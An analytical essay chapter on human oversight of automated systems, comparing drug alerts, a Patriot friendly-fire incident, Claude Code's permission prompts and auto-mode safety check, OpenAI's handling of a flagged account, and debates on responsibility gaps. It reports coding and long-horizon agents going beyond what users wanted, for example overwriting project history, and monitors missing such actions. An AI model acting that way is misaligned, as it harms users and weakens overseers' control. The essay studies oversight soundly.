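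Finally, the experiments tested advice more than questions, because the machine recommended an answer. A governor could instead send the nurse only the facts and ask her to decide. To find out whether that is better, researchers would have to compare four conditions on the same cases and at a realistic frequency: the governor alone, the nurse alone, the nurse with a bare question, and the nurse with a recommendation. This could take a long time, since a nurse who received one question a week would need almost a year to answer fifty.

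## The record of deployed systems that alert or ask a human

Hospitals, armies and software companies already use machines that flag something and leave the decision to a human. Nobody designed these systems as ethical governors, and each shares only part of the structure:

| System | What the machine does | What the human does | Main difference from an ethical governor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribing alerts | Checks a doctor's order against rules | Changes the order or overrides the alert | The human proposes the action |
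| Patriot missile batteries | Classifies an object in the air | Decides whether to fire | No separate component checks the classification |
| Coding agents | Propose commands | Approves or refuses them | The checks protect data and computers |
| Chat monitoring | Flags a conversation | Decides whether to ban the user or call the police | The machine checks what a user does |

Most of the evidence comes from people doing their real work, often for months or years, which the experiments on operators could not reproduce. But it is often hard to tell which of their decisions were right.

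### Doctors who override warnings

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, software checks the order against the patient's record and warns her if, for example, the drug interacts badly with another that the patient takes. She can change the order or override the warning. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites a study by Phansalkar and colleagues in which doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of interaction alerts, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%. Those figures are fairly old, but *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports a similar rate at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, where doctors overrode 6,551 of 7,098 interaction alerts, or 92%, in 2020.

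An override rate does not show how many of the overrides were mistakes. According to the review, one large academic hospital showed its staff an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later check classed 92% of these as clinically insignificant. A doctor with perfect judgement would have overridden those 44 or so alerts and heeded the four that mattered, for an override rate of 92%. A doctor who overrode 92% of the alerts at random would have the same rate but would dismiss about 92% of the ones that mattered.

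Doctors can also override an alert and still follow its advice. In Medina, the most common reason doctors gave for overriding was that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%), followed by that they would adjust the dose as recommended (27%). If they did so, the alert worked in about 60% of the cases that the hospital recorded as overrides. But a reason entered to get past a warning is weak evidence that anybody monitored the patient.

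Sometimes the alert itself is faulty. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that prompts nurses to request a suicide assessment whenever a diagnosis such as depression is on the patient's problem list, even if the patient came into hospital for something else. Another, which reminds doctors to review a patient's home medicines, appears before the pharmacists have finished their part of the review.

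Better evidence that clinicians can override selectively comes from a narrower kind of alert. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings that a patient's genes affect how she breaks down certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. The published counts show a sharp split:

| Patient | Alerts | Overridden |
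|---|---|---|
| Had a previous record of such painkillers | 1,412 | 60% |
| Had no such record | 949 | 4% |

Clinicians also overrode fewer alerts for patients whose genes slowed drug breakdown the most (30%, against 39% for the milder type). They were evidently not overriding alerts indiscriminately. They seem to have reasoned that a patient who had taken the drug before could take it again, which is sensible but not always safe.

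People's responses to alerts probably depend on what the alerts are about. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* analysed 46,212 alerts, also in Saudi Arabia, and found that doctors overrode only 22% in emergency departments, 26% on wards and 29% in outpatient clinics. The most frequent alerts in that study concerned doses above the maximum and major drug interactions. The academic hospital with 48 alerts per admission later cut the number of alerts by three-quarters, and its staff accepted more of those that remained.

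Even a system that people mostly override can be useful. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that clinicians can get into the habit of overriding alerts and miss true ones. But it also cites studies that associate such software with reductions of up to 81% in hospital medication errors. A care home evaluating its governor should therefore count the harmful actions the governor prevented and missed, which would be much more informative than how often the nurse disagreed with it.

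Software that checks a doctor's order resembles a governor in one respect: it compares a proposed action with explicit rules, and a human can reverse the result. But the doctor wrote the order herself, so she has already thought about the patient and has a reason to defend her choice, whereas a nurse who gets a question from a robot has to think the case through from the beginning.

### One minute to decide

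On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base, and killed both crew members. The battery was equipped with Patriot, a system of radar and missiles for shooting down aircraft and other missiles. A Royal Air Force Board of Inquiry investigated. Its findings, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), show how little the crew could have known:

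| What the Patriot crew had | What lay behind it |
|---|---|
| A symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them | The Tornado had begun its descent, and its flight path fitted the computer's very broad criteria for such missiles |
| No reply to the electronic request for identification | The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew did not know about, and the battery lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted mode |
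| No wide picture of the aircraft around them | Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States |

The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on false alarms. They followed the rules of engagement, which allowed them to fire in self-defence. The Board concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

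Human approval did not help here because the crew had no good evidence apart from the machine's, so this was not a simple case of automation bias. The only independent check was the request for identification, and the lack of a reply counted against the aircraft. Arkin's governor can also allow an attack when evidence is missing.

A more cautious rule would treat a missing reply as missing information, but a real anti-radiation missile does not reply either, and it would have hit the crew while they waited. Arkin's argument that a robot can risk holding fire until it is sure does not apply to a battery with a human crew.

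Most of the remedies in the summary concern what people know before they have to decide. The Board said the criteria were too broad and should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The commander who reviewed its report recommended that every aircrew test their transponder with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning respond to every kind of transponder failure. Similarly, a care home could help its night nurse more by keeping patients' records accurate than by telling her to think harder about the robot's messages.

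A Patriot also killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). The public evidence on the Tornado is much more detailed.

### Coding agents that ask permission

Software developers may now answer more permission requests from machines than anyone else. Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked by default before running a command or changing a file. The figures that follow come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in users interrupting its product less.

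Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. As with drug alerts, a careful user would also approve most requests, because most commands are harmless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans the program presented for approval. A plan is easier to judge than a single command, and users may reject one because they prefer another approach. Still, the difference suggests that people look harder at an occasional question about something they care about than at a steady stream of small ones.

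A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips requests for approval. Sixty-two percent of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how supervision differs between new and experienced users:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
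|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the program | 5% | About 9% |

A turn is a stretch of work that lasts until the program stops or the user interrupts it. Anthropic interprets the data as showing that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. The data fit that interpretation, but users who reach 750 sessions may have been different from the start, and they may attempt harder tasks. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the program being slow, stuck or excessive (17%), so the higher interruption rate is not evidence that experienced users catch more dangerous actions.

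Human involvement also seems to fall as tasks get harder. For agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, a human was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of actions on highly complex ones. Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to classify the actions and found that it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower.

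The agent can also stop by itself to ask a question. Claude Code did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. These were its commonest reasons:

| Reason for stopping | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% |
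| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only the last of these resembles escalation by a governor. The others are mostly about how to do the job, and asking which of two methods the user prefers does not necessarily mean the program has detected a risk. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

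### Replacing the question with a check

Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous requests by having a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

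Anthropic then gave the same commands to "auto mode", an automated check that can replace the user's approval. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The two sets of results combine as follows:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the check had missed, or about 5%. A human reviewing the same requests would therefore have added almost nothing to the check. This seriously weakens the case for relying on a human operator to catch a governor's errors. In the earlier example of 10,000 proposed actions, the operator stopped 36 of the 45 risky actions that the governor referred to her, or 80%, but at the testers' rate she would stop about two.

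The experiment probably understates how carefully people would check requests in a care home. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a bad command threatened nothing they cared about, and they saw dozens of harmless requests first. A nurse who got one message a week from the governor might read it properly. In a comment on his weblog, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that constant requests for approval don't produce safe behaviour. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

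Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. This is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

Of the widely used systems in this record, auto mode is the most like an ethical governor. It is separate from the part of the program that chooses actions, and it checks most consequential commands before the program runs them. If it vetoes a command, the program looks for a safer way to proceed. After three vetoes in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode refers the matter to the user. Its rules are mainly about lost data, leaked secrets and damage to shared computers, and none of them covers whether a care robot may hide a pill in soup.

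In tests on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the check blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones. If 50 in 10,000 actions were dangerous, as in the earlier example, and the check caught 83% of them, about half of its vetoes would be justified. In that example, one in twelve of the detector's alerts was justified.

The 83% comes from only 52 actions in which the program had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the check missed the other 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user might ask the program to tidy up a proposed code change, and the check would take this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The equivalent mistake in a care home would be to treat a patient's "do what you like" as consent to crushed pills. Anthropic says it has not found a fix whose benefits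 outweigh its drawbacks.

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, although the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

A check on single actions can also miss harm that builds up over many steps, as Batzorig and colleagues argued. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff used a model built to work alone for long periods, some of its steps looked acceptable one at a time but led to results that nobody would have approved. The company paused internal access and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm.

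OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier tasks and reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones. It doesn't give rates or report how well users judge the alerts. A user who has let an agent work for six hours may struggle to work out in a minute what the agent has been doing.

### A flagged account in Canada

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the secondary school. She then killed herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had flagged and banned her ChatGPT account but had not told the police.

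In a letter to a Canadian minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system detected the account in June 2025 and human reviewers then examined it. They had to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether to refer her to the police. They banned the account, but the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was its threshold for a referral. After the attack, it discovered that she had opened a second account.

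Press reports and lawsuits describe more disagreement inside the company. According to The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, she had described scenarios of gun violence over several days, and about a dozen employees discussed alerting the police before management decided against it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that survivors suing OpenAI allege that its safety team recommended a referral, that leaders vetoed it, and that the company put its reputation first. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "completely untrue" that the people who make these decisions do not prioritise safety. No court has yet decided which account is right.

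On either account, the machine detected the risk and alerted people who had time to think, which is more than the Patriot crew had and more than most critics expect of a governor. The failure came afterwards, in deciding what to do.

The ban worked like a veto. It stopped her from using one account, but the danger was what she might do elsewhere. The reviewers still had to choose between calling the police and respecting her privacy. According to a press report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that needless police contact causes. Many people write about violence because they are working on a novel or are frightened or angry, so a company with hundreds of millions of users could send the police to many harmless people.

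This looks more like a hard case than a strict dilemma. Unlike the care home in the earlier example, OpenAI had not promised secrecy. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* notes that OpenAI's privacy policy for users outside Europe and the United States already allowed it to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public. The policy did not require it to do so. A user may still have a moral claim to privacy regardless of the policy, but few people would think that claim still holds when there is good evidence of a planned massacre. The difficulty was deciding how much evidence was enough.

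"Credible and imminent" combines two different tests. The attack was eight months away, so in June there may have been no imminent threat. But somebody who will kill in eight months is as dangerous as somebody who will kill tomorrow, and there is more time to stop her. The lack of an imminent threat may make calling the police less urgent, but it is a poor reason not to call them at all. The reviewers may have applied the rule correctly and still reached a terrible result, as a verified program can when it follows a bad policy.

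OpenAI has since changed the rule. O'Leary wrote that several months before her letter the company had consulted experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement and made its criteria more flexible, so that a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for a referral. She added that under the new criteria the company would refer the June 2025 account to the police, so the decision would change without any improvement in detection.

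The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of its automated systems' thresholds. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes the current process. Automated systems flag a conversation, then trained staff read it in context and pass serious cases on for a deeper investigation with structured criteria. If the investigation finds an imminent and credible risk to others, the company notifies the police. The company has kept the word "imminent" but now interprets it more loosely.

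In an interview that Fortune (2026) cites, British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for a national standard for when AI companies must alert the authorities. The province has also sued OpenAI, claiming that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the attack. That is hard to establish, partly because local police already knew of the attacker. As Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* reports, the company has refused to show the conversations to the provincial government, so outsiders cannot yet judge how clear the warning was.

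They also cannot tell whether the new rule is better. OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for comparison. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that OpenAI will publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and update it every six months. To be useful, those reports would have to state how many conversations reviewers read, how many they referred, how many referrals were needless, and how many attackers used ChatGPT without being flagged.

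## Who is responsible when the module defers

A governor that refers cases to a human adds one more person who may be to blame when something goes wrong. If a care robot hides a refused pill in a patient's soup and she falls ill, her family may blame the engineers who designed the governor, the people who wrote its constraints, the care home that deployed the robot, or the nurse whom the governor asked for a decision. In war, the commander who deployed the machine may be blamed in the same way as the care home.

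Fair blame requires control and knowledge. In the strict version given in *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), a person is responsible only if he knows the particular facts surrounding his action and can freely choose among suitable alternatives. Taken literally, this would excuse too many people. A nurse who deletes a message unread doesn't know that the patient refused the pill, and a drunk driver has little control over his car, but both could have avoided that position. Fair blame therefore depends on what each person could have done, and what she knew or should have found out.

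### Three ways to fail the patient

Suppose the governor reads "left the white one again" as harmless and never messages the nurse. Or suppose it messages her at three in the morning and she wrongly approves hiding the pill. Or suppose it vetoes the soup and she overrides the veto. The same four parties have different things to answer for:

| | The governor never asks | The nurse answers wrongly | The nurse overrides the veto |
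|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Chose the detector and could measure how often it misses | Chose what the message tells her | Chose what she sees before she overrides |
| Author of the constraints | At fault if no rule covers hidden medicine | At fault if a clear rule could have settled the case | Little to answer for if the veto was right |
| Care home | Chose to rely on the governor's silence | Set her workload and training | Decided who may override |
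| Nurse | Had neither control nor knowledge | Had control, but perhaps little knowledge | Had control and, if she saw the reason for the veto, knowledge |

When the governor never asks, the nurse is blameless unless she had some other reason to check. The designer may be to blame, because although she knew nothing about this patient, she may have known how often her detector fails. The robot-arm governor's model let through about a third of the unacceptable acts in its test. Anyone who sold such a model as a safeguard without disclosing that figure would be to blame, because they would know it was going to fail somebody, even if they didn't know whom. If the designer had instead reduced the errors as far as anybody could and told the care home about the rest, there might be nobody to blame for the same harm.

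When the nurse answers wrongly, her responsibility depends a lot on the message she was sent. "Approve medication plan?" gives her almost no information, whereas a message that mentions the refusal and yesterday's sickness gives her what she needs, provided she has time to read it. In experiments, machine advice has led operators away from correct answers, so a care home that knows this should expect some wrong answers. Even if the nurse was careless, the home is no less to blame for giving her forty patients.

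An operator who overrides the module usually bears the largest share of responsibility. Arkin and colleagues argue that an override turns an autonomous robot into an extension of the soldier, and that the operators must then accept all responsibility. But they shouldn't bear all of it when the system's design contributed to the outcome. If eleven of the last twelve vetoes were false alarms, the designer helped teach the operator to disbelieve the next one. And if she uses the override to stop an attack, but the exclusive-OR rule in Arkin's prototype turns her order into permission to fire, the fault is in the rule, because she had no control over what the robot did.

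### Machines that nobody can predict

Matthias starts with ordinary machines. An operating manual specifies what a machine will do, so it transfers control, and with it responsibility, from the manufacturer to the operator. A man who uses a candle properly and burns down his house is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because candles aren't expected to explode.

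Sometimes nobody is responsible. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars during a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, society accepts the loss as an accident and shares the cost.

This arrangement fails for machines that learn, because they change their own rules after the manufacturer has written the manual. In another of Matthias's examples, an adaptive lift leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had adjusted itself to the traffic in the building. Matthias uses "responsibility gap" for cases like this, in which nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to take responsibility for them. He doesn't think we can realistically give up such machines.

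The lift is a weaker example than it seems. The manufacturer could not predict this wait, but could foresee that minimising the average wait might strand somebody. A fixed rule that sends a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes would have prevented it. Such a rule is a small governor, and somebody decided to leave it out. A governor can therefore narrow the responsibility gap by setting a fixed limit on what an unpredictable component can do.

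How much a governor narrows the responsibility gap depends on how it works. Matthias contrasts symbolic programs, whose facts and rules people can read and correct, with neural networks, which people can test but whose stored information they cannot inspect. Arkin's written constraints are symbolic. The robot arm's governor relies on a neural network, as would any governor that used a language model to find a refusal in a nursing log. People can predict what such a machine will do once it detects a risk, but not whether it will detect one.

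Matthias also considered having the machine ask a human, using the example of a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images. He dismissed the idea because the program was meant for places without an experienced pathologist, and if every machine had an expert beside it, nobody would need the machine. This is a good objection to having an expert check every result. It is a weaker objection to escalating only the doubtful images, because one pathologist could then serve many clinics. But the clinics would depend on the program to pick out those images.

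### Sparrow's argument against killer robots

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, uses the same problem to argue against autonomous weapons. He imagines an aircraft, directed by artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not malfunctioned. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human who did the same would face a charge of war crimes. His argument runs roughly as follows:

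1. An army may use a weapon only if people can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The designers are not responsible, because they built the weapon to make its own decisions.
3. The commanding officer is not responsible, because he does not control those decisions.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. So it is unethical to use such a weapon in war.

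Sparrow defends the first premise as a minimum of respect for the enemy. He writes that an army treats people like vermin when it kills them without anyone answering for it, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why they were killed. He accepts that wars include accidents for which nobody is to blame, but objects to weapons that by their nature typically leave nobody responsible.

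The third premise is the easiest to attack. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) quotes Sparrow's reason for it, that officers would sometimes be "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control". But an officer who sends out a weapon he knows is unpredictable controls that decision. If the weapon kills prisoners, he deserves blame for taking the risk, much like someone who fires blindly into a village. Sparrow could answer that the prisoners' relatives need more than an admission of recklessness, because the officer never chose to kill the prisoners.

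That answer works best for a machine with ends of its own. Sparrow argues that the more a machine's actions come from its own ends, the less anyone else can be held responsible for them. A drone that fires because its detector mistook farmers for soldiers has no such ends. Only its designers and users could be responsible, and some of them may have been careless. The chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* likewise argues that using autonomous systems does not necessarily create a responsibility gap, and adds that such a gap is not necessarily a problem.

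Sparrow also considers requiring an operator to approve each use of lethal force. He thinks this would avoid the dilemma in the short to medium term, but he doubts that armies would keep the requirement. They want autonomous weapons partly for their speed, and having a human approve each shot slows the weapons down. An automated check has since replaced most requests for approval in Anthropic's coding agent, which is a milder version of the same change.

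### Signing for the machine

Arkin and colleagues agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but they think the responsibility advisor can settle who, because the operator accepts the mission's rules in advance. They add two arguments:

- Armies already use weapons with some autonomy, such as cruise missiles, and people don't generally consider them unethical. They attribute the objection to anti-personnel mines to the mines' inability to tell soldiers from civilians. Sparrow thinks that part of what is wrong with mines is that nobody takes responsibility for whom they kill.
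- People can inspect what the robot "believed". At the Nuremberg trials, a soldier who pleaded that he was following orders also had to have believed that his act was permissible and the only reasonable option. With a robot, responsibility returns to those who designed, deployed and commanded it, because they controlled its beliefs.

They concede that it would be naive to expect the advisor to solve every problem of responsibility.

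The difficult question for this reply is whether someone can accept responsibility for what she can neither foresee nor stop. Acceptance has some value, because an operator who has read that the robot must attack convoys had a chance to object and cannot later claim that she didn't know. But suppose the detector fails to recognise a cemetery and the robot attacks the mourners. The operator accepted a rule against attacking cultural property, but she had read nothing to suggest that the detector would miss this cemetery, and she had no reason to intervene because the governor raised no alarm. Inspecting the robot's beliefs afterwards would reveal the error, but it would not show that she could have prevented it.

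The operator's signature can still create an obligation. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan has to pay if the friend defaults, even if he lied to her about his income. She is not to blame for the lie. In the same way, an operator can agree in advance to explain a failure, compensate the victims or resign, but agreeing to be blamed does not make her deserve blame. Arkin's reply therefore closes the gap in liability but only part of the gap in blame.

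Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, defend a version of prior acceptance that does not require the operator to foresee anything. They propose that someone take a socially prestigious office and in return agree to answer for an unpredictable machine, even if only this agreement links her to what it does. Similarly, a minister may resign over a failure in her department that she knew nothing about, and people find this fitting because the post gave her standing and power.

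Whether the proposal answers Sparrow depends on how one reads his first premise. He writes that someone should "accept responsibility, or be capable of being held responsible" for a decision to kill. A senior officer who has taken such an office accepts responsibility, so she seems to meet the first half. But she still could not tell the relatives of the dead the reasons for the killing, which Sparrow thinks they have a right to know. And if the premise is about punishing war criminals, punishing a volunteer who did nothing wrong would not satisfy it.

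The exchange is also fair only if the office holder is free to refuse it and gets something in return. A soldier whose commander orders her to run a mission can't easily refuse to type her name, and a night nurse gets no prestige for supervising a robot. If a care home wants someone to answer for failures nobody could foresee, that should be the home itself or the manufacturer, since they earn money from the robot, can buy insurance and can change the design.

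Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues against Sparrow that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible. This approach is attractive partly because it doesn't require a single culprit. A general who approves a weapon for use near civilians, an officer who picks the mission and an operator who ignores a warning can each answer for their own decision. But someone has to assign these decisions clearly beforehand, or each person can blame the others.

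### The nearest human

Organisations that fail to do this may leave the blame with whoever was closest to the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this problem the "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, a human operator takes the blame when an automated system they had limited control over fails, and this protects the system and its makers.

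Her concept fits, with some qualifications, a crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber's software was driving struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel as the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

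| Time before the crash | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The car detected Herzberg but did not classify her as a pedestrian |
| From then on | The software kept changing its classification, and each change discarded the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path |
| 1.2 seconds | The software recognised the danger, but a built-in delay of one second held back its response |
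| 0.2 seconds | The car sounded an alert |

Uber had not programmed the software to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk. The company had added the delay to prevent needless braking after false alarms. It had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking so the two systems would not interfere with each other, and had stopped sending a second employee in each car.

Vasquez was looking down for most of the last seconds before the crash. The police said she had been streaming a television programme on her phone, but her lawyers disputed that she was watching it. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and ineffective supervision of its drivers as contributing factors, along with weak state oversight.

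The legal outcomes for Uber and Vasquez were very different. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks, and in 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging the company with a crime. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, because she had a brake and a steering wheel, and watching the road was her job. If she was watching a programme, she deserves some blame. But long uneventful drives make anyone's attention wander, and the company that took away the second employee had reason to know this. It is unfair that only the person with the least power over the design got a criminal record.

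The alert was the closest thing to escalation in this case, but it came with only 0.2 seconds left, too late for her to act. A system log would still record that the machine had warned its operator. Investigators looking into a failed governor should therefore check whether it sent a question to a human and how long before the harm the question arrived.

### When oversight is effective

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out what an operator needs if her supervision is to reduce risk. They give four conditions and treat them as jointly necessary and sufficient. Applied to the night nurse, they look like this:

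| Condition | What it requires | How the nurse could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change what the system does or its effects | Her answer arrives after the robot has served the soup |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it | The message leaves out the refusal |
| Self-control | She can decide on an action and carry it out | She is too exhausted to concentrate |
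| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk, while weighing other interests suitably | Her employer rewards her for every pill taken |

Sterz and colleagues say that a broken stop button gives the overseer no causal power. They also warn that the job can be too dull for a normal person to keep her mind on, so that even a conscientious overseer would be ineffective.

They argue that the first three conditions amount to moral responsibility, so an operator is effective if and only if she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. If the nurse had no time or information, she was not responsible for preventing the harm, but she was not an effective safeguard either. The care home, like any firm that puts a human beside a machine, therefore cannot tell the inspectors that she made the robot safe and then, after an accident, excuse its own choices by saying that nobody in her position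 could have noticed the danger.

The formula is too lenient in one respect. If the nurse turns off her phone to watch a film, she lacks knowledge when the message arrives, so on a strict reading she isn't responsible for what follows. Most people would say she is, because she could have left the phone on. Vasquez's case is similar. The conditions work well for judging whether oversight was effective at a given moment, but blame also depends on why it failed.

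Sterz and colleagues also deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is enough, since a factory robot and a university admissions program need different kinds of supervision. A care home can therefore use their definition to decide what to look at, but not to determine whether its supervision is sufficient.

A governor that selects which cases the operator reviews can improve her knowledge of them, because she has fewer to study. Requiring her to explain her decisions can make her more careful, but having to file a report for each override may discourage justified ones. As in Arkin's design, a care home should make it easy for the nurse to stop the robot and harder for her to lift a veto.

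Role conflicts are another risk. A hiring manager who must both choose the best candidates and check the program for unfairness may neglect the check when it interferes with hiring. On the condition about intentions, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that designers cannot rule out bad intentions but can make good ones more likely by making oversight satisfying and letting people see that their contribution matters. A nurse who never finds out what her answers led to gets little satisfaction from the work and little sense that her contribution matters.

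### Whom people blame

Judges and jurors may not apply any of these conditions. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, studied how people divide blame when a human and a machine share control. Participants read about hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could take over, and either could be a human or a machine.

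In some stories the main driver was on a safe course until the second driver intervened and caused the death. Participants put more blame on the second driver, who alone had made a mistake, whether it was a human or a machine. In other stories the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to intervene, so both had made a mistake. When one was a human and the other a machine, participants assigned less of the blame to the machine.

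The pattern suggests that an operator who overrides a governor's correct veto would get most of the blame, which is often fair. It also suggests that people will blame the operator more than the governor when the governor fails to flag a danger and she fails to notice it. That would be unfair if the design tells her to wait for questions, because she would have no duty to watch, unlike the second driver in the stories.

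Awad and colleagues worry that juries could be too lenient with makers of faulty automated cars, and suggest that national laws may have to set the safety standards instead. The outcome in Tempe is consistent with their result, but people also had reason to blame Vasquez because of the phone, regardless of any bias in favour of machines.

Such experiments measure whom people blame, not whether the blame is fair. If most participants blame the nurse, that helps predict how her colleagues, her employer or a jury may treat her, but it does not establish that she had control or knew enough to be responsible. Jurors who hear weeks of evidence about software might also judge differently from participants who read a short story about a crash.

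### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, which Sterz and colleagues analyse, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and so reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

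- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must give this task to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties cover most of Sterz and colleagues' conditions, but the Act barely addresses the operator's intentions. They also criticise the list as a loose collection that combines a concrete stop button with a vague demand for understanding. The list mentions no bias except automation bias, and experiments suggest that warning people about a machine's faults does little to change their behaviour. Technical standards and, in a dispute, the courts must decide much of what "appropriate and proportionate"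 means.

The Act places these duties on providers and on the organisations that use their systems, which partly protects against the moral crumple zone. After an accident, a court could ask whether the care home gave its nurse the training and authority she needed, not only what she did. But Article 14 does not determine who is to blame for a particular harm.

It also does not apply yet, because an amending law postponed the duties for many high-risk systems, which were due to take effect in August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, which could include a care robot that counts as a medical device. The Act excludes systems used solely for military purposes, so it would not cover a robot like Arkin's.

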